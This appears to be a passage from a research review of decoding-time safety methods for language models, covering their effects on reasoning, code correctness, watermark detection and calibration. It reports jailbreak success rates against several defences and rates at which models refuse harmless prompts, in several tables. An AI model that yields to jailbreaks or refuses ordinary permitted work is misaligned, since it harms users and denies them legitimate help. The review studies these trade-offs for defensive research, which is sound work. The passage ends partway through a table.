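A system can also add a cue only when a reasoning step looks unsafe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a method in which a guard model scores each reasoning step. If a step scores too low, the software discards it, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the answer safe.

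The researchers tested models that take both images and text, using jailbreaks. Accuracy is the score on MathVista, a test of mathematics problems with images:

| Method | Successful jailbreaks | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| ZeroThink | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| LessThink | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Zero-shot SAFEPATH | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

ZeroThink protected these models much less than it had the text models. One likely reason is that the attacks were jailbreaks, some hidden in images, whereas *SafeChain*'s 310 requests were direct. The scoring was also strict, since a jailbreak counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful.

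SafeThink raised the average response time on jailbreak prompts from about 7.6 seconds to 7.9. Its accuracy on mathematics problems did not change, probably because the guard seldom flagged them. It is therefore unclear how much the cue would hurt a solution if the guard flagged a problem by mistake.

Steering can also be conditional within the chain of thought. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a separate vector for each of 20 safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. The method adds a vector only when the model's activations are closer to those typical of unsafe text than to those typical of safe text. This is meant to catch harmful details in the reasoning as well as in the answer, because a model may work out how to poison someone before it refuses to explain.

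In a 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, the method reduced unsafe outputs by 41% and kept 97.7% of the model's average accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and BBH (a set of varied reasoning tasks). A model that averages 70% would lose 1.6 points at that rate. This was the best balance between safety and accuracy among the three models the researchers steered. They did not test competition mathematics.

### Checking steps while a small model drafts them

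Ordinary speculative sampling, in which a large model checks tokens drafted by a small model, should not change what the large model writes. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found no detectable change in safety when models used it and always chose the most likely token. In SpecReason, a faster variant, the small model drafts whole reasoning steps, and the large model accepts any step it rates highly enough, even one it would have written differently.

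Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec* (not the group behind SafeDecoding), add a safety check to this process. A small classifier reads the large model's activations at the end of each drafted step. If the step looks unsafe, the software deletes it, inserts a reminder to check for harm, has the small model write 20 alternatives and keeps the safest. Here are the results for Qwen3-32B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model writing the drafts:

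| Method | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 65% | 1% | 98% | 79% | 58% | 1.00× |
| SpecReason, no safety check | 67% | 8% | 93% | 76% | 53% | 2.14× |
| SafeDecoding | 32% | 20% | 96% | 74% | 55% | 0.82× |
| SecDecoding | 22% | 42% | 95% | 75% | 56% | 0.61× |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 96% | 78% | 52% | 2.06× |

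SafeSpec was much safer than the other methods and lost only 1 or 2 points in mathematics. Its 6-point loss on GPQA probably comes from drafting, since SpecReason, which also drafts but has no safety check, lost 5 points. Drafting probably also explains why a 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled model's GSM8K score fell from 98% to 90% with both methods. In that model, SafeSpec reduced successful jailbreaks from 51% to 7%, while SafeDecoding reduced them to 9% and lost only 1 point on GSM8K.

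SafeSpec also shows that results depend heavily on what the model does after the classifier flags a step. Qwen3-32B refused 73% of the harmless prompts in XSTest when it had to refuse at the first flag, but only 10% when it could go back and try again. Retrying was not safe enough without a reminder, since 44% of jailbreaks still succeeded. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that choosing the safest of up to 20 attempts did not make the reasoning safe enough unless the software also added a cue.

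### Arithmetic with harmful wording

A safety intervention can improve accuracy. In *SafeMath*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) rewrote about 1,900 GSM8K problems to include violence, fraud, abuse or other harmful subjects while keeping the arithmetic the same. The model should solve each problem without repeating the harmful content, so a refusal counts as a failure.

They built one steering vector from pairs of safe and unsafe answers and another from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The software adds them at every layer and token, then rescales the residual stream to its original length. These are the accuracies on the rewritten problems:

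| Model | No intervention | Safety instruction in the prompt | Safety vector | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2-Llama 8B | 84.9% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| OpenMath2-Llama 70B | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 86.9% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 78.2% | 70.9% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.7% | 49.0% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

The safety vector did not lower accuracy in any model, but only the two Llama models clearly improved. In the larger Llama model, a written instruction worked just as well. In Qwen3, the instruction lowered accuracy by almost 29 points, so prompting can reduce accuracy more than the vector does.

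Basu and colleagues suggest that the vector helps by shifting the model's attention from the harmful words to the numbers. An analysis of which words influenced the 8-billion-parameter model's answers fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the gain may not carry over to ordinary problems, which have no harmful wording.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated too, because the researchers tried 16 combinations of steering strengths per model and picked the best, apparently using the same problems on which they measured the gains. The safety benefit was also modest. When people rated 200 answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, they judged 40.5% safe without steering and 50% safe with both vectors.

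### Can school mathematics stand in for longer tasks?

School mathematics problems are better for revealing a serious problem than for ruling one out, because they are short. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and SafeMath used only those with two or three. Under the simple formula above, a fall in per-step accuracy from 99% to 97% lowers the success rate by about 4 percentage points over two steps, 14 over eight and 39 over fifty. A loss of 1 point on five-step problems, which would be hard to detect in most tests, could become about 6 points over fifty steps.

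The ZeroThink results show a similar pattern. The 14-billion-parameter model's score fell by 19 points on MATH-500 and by 57 points on AIME. AIME problems need harder ideas as well as more steps, so length may not explain the whole difference. But someone who saw only the MATH-500 result would greatly underestimate the damage.

AIME's own weakness is its small size. If a model solves half of 30 problems in one attempt each, the 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either side. A fall from 21 problems to 4 is clearly real, but a change from 21 to 22 does not rule out a moderate loss. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which tests a training method, averages results over 16 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of luck in any one attempt, but the exam still has only 30 problems.

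Agent tasks add risks that mathematics tests do not measure. A mistaken refusal at any step can end the task. If an intervention wrongly refuses 1% of steps and each refusal is independent, about 40% of 50-step tasks will include at least one. An agent may also take an action that it cannot undo, such as deleting a file, even if it notices the mistake later.

Few studies appear to have tested how decoding-time safety methods affect success on long agent tasks, and the studies of SAFEPATH, SafeThink, SafeSpec and SafeMath did not. Suitable tests are beginning to appear. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses tasks that average 14.7 turns and separately counts safe completions, unsafe completions and refusals of harmless requests. So far, it has compared models rather than interventions.

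Short agent tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), allowing ten turns instead of four in the same 180 scenarios raised the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%.

The closest evidence on performance comes from *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which one agent supervises others during search tasks and tries to keep them on track. In a system of five agents, an untrained supervisor made the results worse, while a trained one improved them by 5.34 points. The supervisor was meant to help with the task, not to prevent harm, so a safety intervention could have a different effect.

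## What happens to code?

Security rules that make a model use or avoid certain phrases have lowered the share of working programs by between almost zero and 32 percentage points. The better of two methods for enforcing them reduced that share by at most 12 points and raised the share of programs that both work and are secure in every model tested. The other method did worse on both measures. Watermarks strong enough to detect have lowered the share of working programs by up to 18 points, or up to 8 when the software adds them only where the model is uncertain. Nearly all of these tests use short, self-contained functions, and none measures how the refusal methods described earlier affect code.

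### Why code needs its own tests

A reader can get past an odd word in an essay, but one wrong token can stop a program from running. Some tokens in code are also nearly forced. After `for i in range`, an opening bracket is almost the only option, whereas the name of a new variable could be nearly anything. A model usually gives a forced token most of the probability, so a moderate logit bias is unlikely to change it. But a program contains many such tokens, and an error in any of them can break it.

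Researchers can check code by running it. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of programs that pass a set of tests when the model gets one attempt. These tests check what a program should do, but not what an attacker could make it do. A program that pastes a user's text straight into a database command may pass every test and still let an attacker delete the database.

### Secure programs that do nothing

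*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks in C, C++ and Python that covers 34 types of security weakness. Unit tests check whether each program works, and two static analysers, which examine code without running it, check for weaknesses. The main score, secure-pass@1, is the share of programs that pass both checks.

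An older score measured the share of distinct compiled programs that had no detected weaknesses, without checking whether they worked. Fu and colleagues show that this score can be misleading by testing SVEN, a method that places trained vectors before the model's input to push it towards secure code. In CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, SVEN raised the older score from 54% to 72%. One program counted as secure contained only comments. The share of working programs fell from 50% to 43%, and the share that were both working and secure rose only from 26% to 29%.

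Asking a model for secure code can have the same effect. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) put a comment stressing security at the top of each task. StarCoder2-7B's score on the older measure rose from 61% to 82%, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 73% to 20%. Models given this comment often wrote only more comments and no code.

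### Security rules made of keywords

Fu and colleagues also tested constrained decoding, in which a person writes rules for each task based on common security practice. Negative rules block certain phrases. Positive rules require them, such as `snprintf` in place of the riskier `sprintf`, or a check that a position lies inside an array.

An ordinary mask can forbid a phrase but cannot make one appear in a sensible place. The software therefore develops several partial programs, or beams, at once. At each step it extends some with the next token of a required phrase and others with tokens the model generates. It then groups the programs by how close they are to meeting the rules and keeps the most likely ones in each group.

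The fair comparison is with the same search without rules, because the search alone raised CodeGen's pass@1 by 11 points over ordinary sampling:

| Model | Working, no rules | Working, with rules | Working and secure, no rules | Working and secure, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 61.4% | 61.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 77.6% | 70.8% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 78.4% | 76.2% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
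| Llama 3 8B | 82.2% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 80.7% | 71.9% | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 81.7% | 69.8% | 49.0% | 60.9% |

Without rules, about 33% of CodeLlama's programs worked but were insecure. The rules cut this to 9%. On net, half of that reduction went to secure working programs and half to programs that did not work. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a public website, but not for a private script that no attacker will reach.

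These results depend on conditions that a general coding assistant would not have. Whoever wrote the rules knew which weakness each task was likely to produce. The software also kept generating programs until ten obeyed the rules or it had made 100 attempts. The scores do not reflect that extra computation.

A second method, MuCoLa, revises all the tokens of a program together instead of writing from left to right. With MuCoLa, 46% of StarCoder2's programs worked, compared with 78% under the beam search without rules. The share that were both working and secure fell from 46% to 40%. One problem was that MuCoLa confused "[" with "(", a mistake that hardly matters in prose but can break a program.

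### Security advice from a small model

Newer methods let a small model with security training suggest tokens, so that nobody has to write rules for each task. In CoSec+, the small expert proposes the next token, and the software accepts it if

large model's probability ÷ expert's probability > 0.3

If the proposal fails the test, the large model chooses a token by itself. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoGATE* that this test favours guesses. Suppose the expert gives its proposal a probability of 90% and the large model gives it 20%. The ratio is 0.22, so the software rejects the proposal even though the expert is confident. If the expert is unsure and gives its proposal only 5%, while the large model gives it 2%, the ratio is 0.4 and the software accepts it.

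CoGATE uses the expert only when its confidence passes a threshold. The table shows the version that measures confidence by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The CWEval benchmark runs tests for both function and security in five programming languages.

| Model | HumanEval: original | HumanEval: CoSec+ | HumanEval: CoGATE | CWEval, working and secure: original | CWEval: CoSec+ | CWEval: CoGATE |
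|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 17.0% | 14.0% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| StarCoder 1B | 11.6% | 16.7% | 16.4% | 8.1% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| StarCoder 7B | 19.5% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70.2% | 68.2% | 70.9% | 13.6% | 16.4% | 19.8% |

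CoSec+ lowered HumanEval scores by 2 to 3 points in three models. The confidence check recovered the loss in two of them but made it worse in StarCoder 7B. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so differences of this size are uncertain. Scores rose in the other three models, which is harder to explain. Developers also train the expert to write working code, which might account for the gains, but Hu and colleagues skipped that step for StarCoder 1B, which gained the most.

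Running a second model at every step also slows generation. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports that CoSec, the predecessor of CoSec+, made it two to three times slower. DeepGuard's method avoids most of this slowdown by calculating one security adjustment from the prompt and using it for the whole answer. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) describes another successor to CoSec, SCoDE, which uses a trained matrix to steer the model at its output layer.

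### Rules that remove only broken programs

Security rules often block programs that would have worked, but a rule that blocks only programs that could never run should, in principle, not reduce performance. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) introduces such a rule for TypeScript, a language that checks types before a program runs. A type is a kind of value, such as a number or text, and passing a number to a function that expects text is a type error. Type errors caused about 94% of the compilation failures in the paper's tests, and syntax errors caused the other 6%.

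After each proposed token, the checker tests whether some continuation could still give a correctly typed program. If the model has written `parseInt(num` and `num` is a number, the checker rejects a comma but allows `.toString()`, which turns the number into the text that `parseInt` requires. The smallest model's first choice passed this check 99.4% of the time. Even so, the median time per problem rose by an average of 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems.

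The method more than halved compilation errors and slightly raised the share of working programs for every model. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that already compiled and regenerated only those that did not. Programs that do not compile fail their tests, so regenerating them could hardly have lowered that share. Some of the gain may also come from the second attempt, since the unconstrained models had only one.

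Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same six models with the rule always on. The table shows the share of working programs on HumanEval:

| Model | Mündler and colleagues: no rule | Rule for failures only | Biagiola and colleagues: no rule | Rule always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
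| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 46.5% |

The always-on results come from a setting with little randomness. With more randomness, the losses ranged from 1 to 9 points, and the two smallest were not statistically significant.

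The rule did harm because the checker covers only part of TypeScript. It would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without it. For example, the checker rejects programs that use a function before defining it, which TypeScript allows. In one problem, the model wrote `is` and was about to continue with `Palindrome`, a function it planned to define further down. The checker blocked this, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

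The proof that masking cannot hurt a permitted answer does not apply here, because the rule forbids the answer the model was going to give. Biagiola and colleagues confirmed the cause with TOML, a simple format for settings files that a checker can cover fully. A complete checker improved results by 2.5% in a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% in a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from the checker, results fell by up to 97%.

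A developer could apply security rules the way Mündler and colleagues applied type rules, by letting the model write freely, scanning the program, and regenerating only what the scanner flags. This would leave most good programs unchanged, but not those the scanner flags by mistake.

### Watermarks

A watermark guards against a different harm. It leaves a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output so that a detector can later recognise the text or code as machine-written, which could help to trace malware or copied work. In the most common method, the software splits the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list at every step and applies a logit bias to the green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but a detector that can reproduce the secret lists counts the green tokens and calculates:

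*z* = (*G* − *γN*) ÷ √(*N* × *γ* × (1 − *γ*))

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green tokens, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The result is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds the count expected by chance.

Code is hard to watermark because programs are often short and many of their tokens are forced, meaning that only one choice is correct. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) found that human solutions in three Python benchmarks averaged only 57 tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 40 of a program's 57 tokens are forced. About 20 of the forced tokens will be green by chance. Even if the bias makes all 17 unforced tokens green, the total is 37 and *z* is only 2.3. A stronger bias could make more of the forced tokens green, but only by replacing correct tokens with wrong ones. In one of their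 examples, the correct word after `return` was `sum`, which was red. The model wrote `mean`, which was green, and the program failed.

Their method, SWEET, applies the bias only where the model's entropy is above a threshold. At those points several tokens are often acceptable, such as different names for a variable, so changing the choice is less likely to break the code. The detector also skips the low-entropy tokens. In the example above, it would count only the 17 free tokens, all of them green, and *z* would rise to 4.1. However, the detector has to run a language model over the code to calculate the entropy.

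The two methods were compared on StarCoder at settings where the detector would rank a watermarked program above a human-written one at least 90% of the time. DS-1000 is a set of data science problems.

| Working programs | No watermark | Bias on every token | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

SWEET's watermark was easier to detect than the ordinary watermark on HumanEval but slightly harder to detect on the other two benchmarks, so the comparisons on those two slightly favor SWEET. It still lost more than a quarter of the working programs on DS-1000. Another watermark in the study, EXP-EDIT, caused almost no loss, but its detector did little better than guessing.

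Later studies confirm that SWEET lowers benchmark scores. *MATRIX* (2026) measured losses of up to 7.6% on a version of MBPP and 2.4% on a version of HumanEval. *SWaRL* (2026) found that both SWEET and the ordinary green list lowered scores on four benchmarks. Both papers propose watermarking methods that don't change decoding. MATRIX rewrites finished code into equivalent forms, with almost no loss, and SWaRL trains the model itself to produce the watermark.

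Watermarking code after it is written does not always remove the trade-off between detectability and correctness. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a model rewrites finished code to add a watermark, and settings that make the watermark easier to detect still tend to break more programs. For watermarks added during generation, *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) found that beam search generally balanced detectability and correctness better than random sampling, possibly because it stays closer to the model's most likely tokens.

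### Steering, and the tests that are missing

Only one study appears to have steered a model's activations for a safety purpose and then run the resulting code. Wendlinger and colleagues built a vector from 50 pairs of secure and insecure Python snippets and added it to the activations at one layer, both while the model processed the task and while it generated code.

On CodeGuard+, the share of working programs rose by 3 to 4 points in Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, hardly changed in Llama 2 and StarCoder2, and fell by 2.4 points in CodeLlama. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose in all six models, by between 1 and 7.5 points. Four of the models were also tested on CWEval, where the share of working programs changed by between −1.6 and +3.9 points.

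The smallest of these changes mean little. Steering towards insecure code should have lowered the share of secure working programs, but it slightly raised it in two models. The study's confidence intervals come from ten runs on the same 91 tasks, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other tasks. Still, none of the six models' performance fell nearly as far as it did in mathematics under strong refusal steering. That may be because the vector was weak or pointed towards better code, and a refusal vector might do far more damage.

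*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) steered three models towards particular programming languages and libraries and found that stronger steering could make the output worse. It provides less evidence about task performance because it had a language model judge whether each answer used the intended language or library, which does not measure whether the code works.

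No one appears to have tested safety-related steering on HumanEval, LiveCodeBench's competition problems, or repository tasks, in which a model has to change a large existing program. The chat and mathematics results for SafeDecoding and activation capping do not show how those methods affect code. Some methods cannot handle repository work at all. For instance, the TypeScript checker does not support programmer-defined classes, which large programs use constantly.

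Newer benchmarks might also change the findings for methods that have already been tested. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, re-tested ten techniques for improving code, most of which act outside decoding. In the two strongest of the four models, almost all the techniques lowered scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. None caused a clear change on competition problems published after the models' training ended. Kadam suggests that much of the HumanEval+ loss is specific to that benchmark, which is nearly solved and has probably leaked into training data.

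Kadam also compared 66 techniques, from families that include constrained decoding, with the simpler method of having Gemma 4 31B write several programs and a ranking program pick the best. Only one technique clearly beat this method on the quality it was meant to improve, no more than expected by chance, and 22 did worse. The security techniques reduced analyser warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure.

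## What happens to calibration?

Decoding-time interventions can make a model's confidence much more or less accurate, but no one appears to have reliably measured how refusal or harmlessness interventions affect it. The best evidence comes from studies that steered confidence on purpose. In one, the calibration error of three models fell from 15–36 percentage points to 3–11.

### Two ways to score confidence

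Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better for both measures.

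Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five answers, three of which are right, and 60% confident in the other five, three of which are also right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 15 points. For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The average over all ten answers is 0.285.

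If the model instead gave 60% for every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.24. Its confidence would match its overall accuracy but wouldn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Reporting only ECE can hide this problem.

### Probability and stated confidence

A model's "confidence" can mean the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, or the number it writes when asked how sure it is. The two can differ widely. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured both for Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68 points for the token probabilities and 15 for the stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also treats them separately, with a different steering vector for each in Gemma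 4 31B.

An intervention can change either a model's stated confidence or the probability of its answer without changing the other. Adding a bias to the token "90" while the model is rating an answer it has already given raises the stated confidence but doesn't change the answer's probability. A mask that allows only the letters A to D changes the probability of the chosen letter, but not necessarily the confidence the model states when asked afterwards.

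A model's stated confidence may also depend little on whether its answer is right. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, took confident wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B and edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have given a different answer. They selected cases in which substituting the correct answer lowered the model's confidence, and found that substituting another plausible wrong answer lowered it nearly as much. They conclude that the model's stated confidence depends more on what it has said than on what is true.

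### How each family could disturb calibration

Masking rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens, which can improve or worsen calibration. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives "B" 30%, "C" 10% and the remaining 60% to words that would begin a sentence, such as "The". A mask that allows only answer letters raises "B" to 75%. This improves calibration if "B" is right three-quarters of the time in such cases, but the model now looks overconfident if "B" is right only half the time.

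Studies that record only probabilities can't tell these cases apart. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that masking consistently lowered entropy, so the model's choices looked more certain. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the average token probability under masking was only 0.39, compared with 0.53 when the model wrote a free draft first. Neither result compares confidence with accuracy. Masking can also distort the probability of a whole answer, as in the earlier two-path example. (*AdapTrack* (2025) derives the general formula.)

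A logit bias of 1 towards "No" raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If "No" is right half the time in such cases, that probability is 23 points too high. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which safety adjustments to the logits concentrate probability on a few refusal tokens and the model repeats its refusal instead of stopping. Judging by its token probabilities, the model would seem very certain, even though the repeated text contains almost no information.

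For masks and biases, the software can partly remedy the problem by keeping the original logits and calculating confidence from them, although the intervention may already have changed the text the model is continuing.

Guided generation could change the confidence a model states if the reward model or judge scores some wordings higher than others. For example, a judge that gives cautious wording higher scores may pick an answer that ends "I'm about 60% sure" over an otherwise identical one that ends "I'm about 90% sure", regardless of the model's accuracy.

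Steering can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. When Miao and Ungar asked Mistral 7B how likely it was to solve mathematics problems, its average stated confidence was 65%. Steering in one direction lowered this to 23%, and steering in the other raised it to 99%. The model was only rating itself, and its ability to solve the problems was the same.

An intervention can also make a model overconfident if it lowers accuracy without an equal drop in confidence. Phi-3 Mini lost 12.5 points on GSM8K under the milder refusal clamp. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure calibration, but if the model's confidence had matched its original accuracy and had not changed under the clamp, it would have become overconfident by 12.5 points.

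It is less clear whether steering a model towards refusal also changes its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered models towards high or low confidence and compared how often they declined to answer. But even if confidence affects refusals, steering refusals may not affect confidence. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for refusing due to lack of knowledge and refusing for safety. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more of the prompts they had accepted, but the reasons they gave differed. Adding the safety direction may therefore leave a model's sense of what it knows largely unchanged, though nobody checked this against accuracy.

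### Steering confidence on purpose

Miao and Ungar aimed to make models' stated confidence match their accuracy. They built a steering vector by asking models the same questions under eleven instructions that called for different levels of confidence. They then used a probe, a simple predictor trained on the model's activations, to estimate how likely the model was to get each question right. This estimate set the steering strength for each question, lowering confidence where it was too high and raising it where it was too low.

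| ECE on mathematics, in points | No steering | Prompting method (SteerConf) | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, though the figures in the table range from about three times to eleven. They steered the model in a separate run where it only rated its confidence, so the steering could not damage its solutions. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same run, accuracy fell as the steering moved confidence further. Miao and Ungar also averaged 50 ratings per question, and the single rating a user would normally see could be less accurate. Their main comparison leaves out the simpler option of showing the user the probe's estimate without steering.

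Zhao and colleagues had the model answer first and steered it only while it rated the answer. The software subtracted an "overconfidence" vector from ten parts of the model that they had linked to inflated ratings. Accuracy could not change, because the answer was already fixed. The table shows ECE in points on PopQA and NQOpen, which are tests of factual knowledge, and on MMLU:

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU |
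|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 17.1 |
| 0.3 | 24.5 | 29.5 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |

A middle strength usually worked best, and beyond it the gains levelled off or partly reversed, though Llama on MMLU was still improving at 0.8. The best strength also depended on the measure. For Llama on PopQA, ECE was lowest at 0.6, but the Brier score was better at 0.5 (0.146, against 0.161 at 0.6). The stronger setting may have pushed most answers towards the same confidence, as in the example where the model gave 60% every time.

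Zhao and colleagues also tried correcting these ratings with Platt scaling, which uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a corrected figure. It gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four cases they compared. A developer could apply the same correction to a model that a safety intervention had made overconfident, but would need marked answers from the model with the intervention running. If the model's confidence no longer differed between right and wrong answers, the correction could not restore that difference.

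*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) improved both accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice questions. Its probe reads the activations for each option and predicts how far the option's probability is from what it should be. CORAL then adds these corrections to the probabilities. If A has 50%, B 40% and C 10%, and the corrections are −15, +15 and 0 points, A falls to 35% and B rises to 55%, so B overtakes A. Because CORAL reads the activations but changes the output probabilities, it is closer to re-weighting than to activation steering.

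On average across three models of about 7 billion parameters, CORAL improved accuracy by 10% and ECE by 50%, but the two did not always improve together. On MMLU, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2% and its ECE fell from 18.5 points to 3.3. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, its accuracy rose by 13.5 points but its ECE hardly changed. The method requires thousands of labeled questions and a fixed list of options, so it is hard to apply to open-ended answers.

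All three methods target confidence or correctness, and the researchers chose their settings accordingly. Developers of refusal methods instead choose a direction and strength that stop harmful answers. The studies show that confidence responds readily to changes made during generation, so a safety intervention could affect it too, but they don't show whether confidence would rise or fall, or by how much.

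### The closest direct measurement

The CORAL study also tested inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers some of a model's attention heads towards truthful answers. Truthfulness is not refusal, but ITI does not aim to improve calibration, so any change in calibration is a side effect. Here are some of the results, with the Brier score multiplied by 100:

| Model and test | Accuracy: none → ITI | ECE: none → ITI | Brier: none → ITI |
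|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RACE | 61.4 → 61.5 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 19.7 → 17.8 |
| DeepSeek, RACE | 55.7 → 55.6 | 4.4 → 16.6 | 21.2 → 19.1 |
| Mistral, HellaSwag | 81.2 → 74.4 | 32.9 → 12.2 | 24.3 → 21.8 |
| Mistral, multiple-choice mathematics | 44.9 → 27.6 | 20.2 → 75.9 | 29.4 → 51.6 |

Taken at face value, the RACE results show that steering can nearly quadruple ECE without changing accuracy. But the Brier score improved on the same test, and ECE improved on HellaSwag.

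The ITI figures are also open to doubt. With ITI, all three models had 3.77 times their unsteered ECE and 0.614 times their unsteered accuracy on the mathematics test. Separate tests of three models would almost never agree so closely. Mistral's ECE of 75.9 is odd too, because a model with 27.6% accuracy would have an ECE of only about 72 if it were fully confident in every answer. CORAL's results do not share this pattern, but someone should repeat the ITI tests before anyone relies on them.

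Broader studies of side effects do not show what happens to calibration either. None of the 15 measures Yang and colleagues used assesses calibration. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used a language model to score how openly the wording of answers disclosed uncertainty, but did not check whether that uncertainty was justified.

Training can also harm calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to compare models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. ECE rose from 1.8 points to 26.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.7 to 26.4 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. That training covers much more than safety, so we can't attribute the whole increase to safety training. But the increase does mean that a decoding-time intervention often starts from a badly calibrated model, whose calibration it might improve or worsen.

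### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would apply several safety interventions to the same models, at strengths that produce equal refusal rates on harmful requests. It would measure calibration on harmless questions with checkable answers, including some that need written reasoning. The comparison would include a system prompt with instructions to be equally cautious and, for steering, random vectors of the same length.

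The model would answer each question and then rate its confidence, with the intervention running at different stages:

| Intervention running | What a change in calibration would reveal |
|---|---|
| While answering only | Whether the model's ratings keep up with changes in its accuracy |
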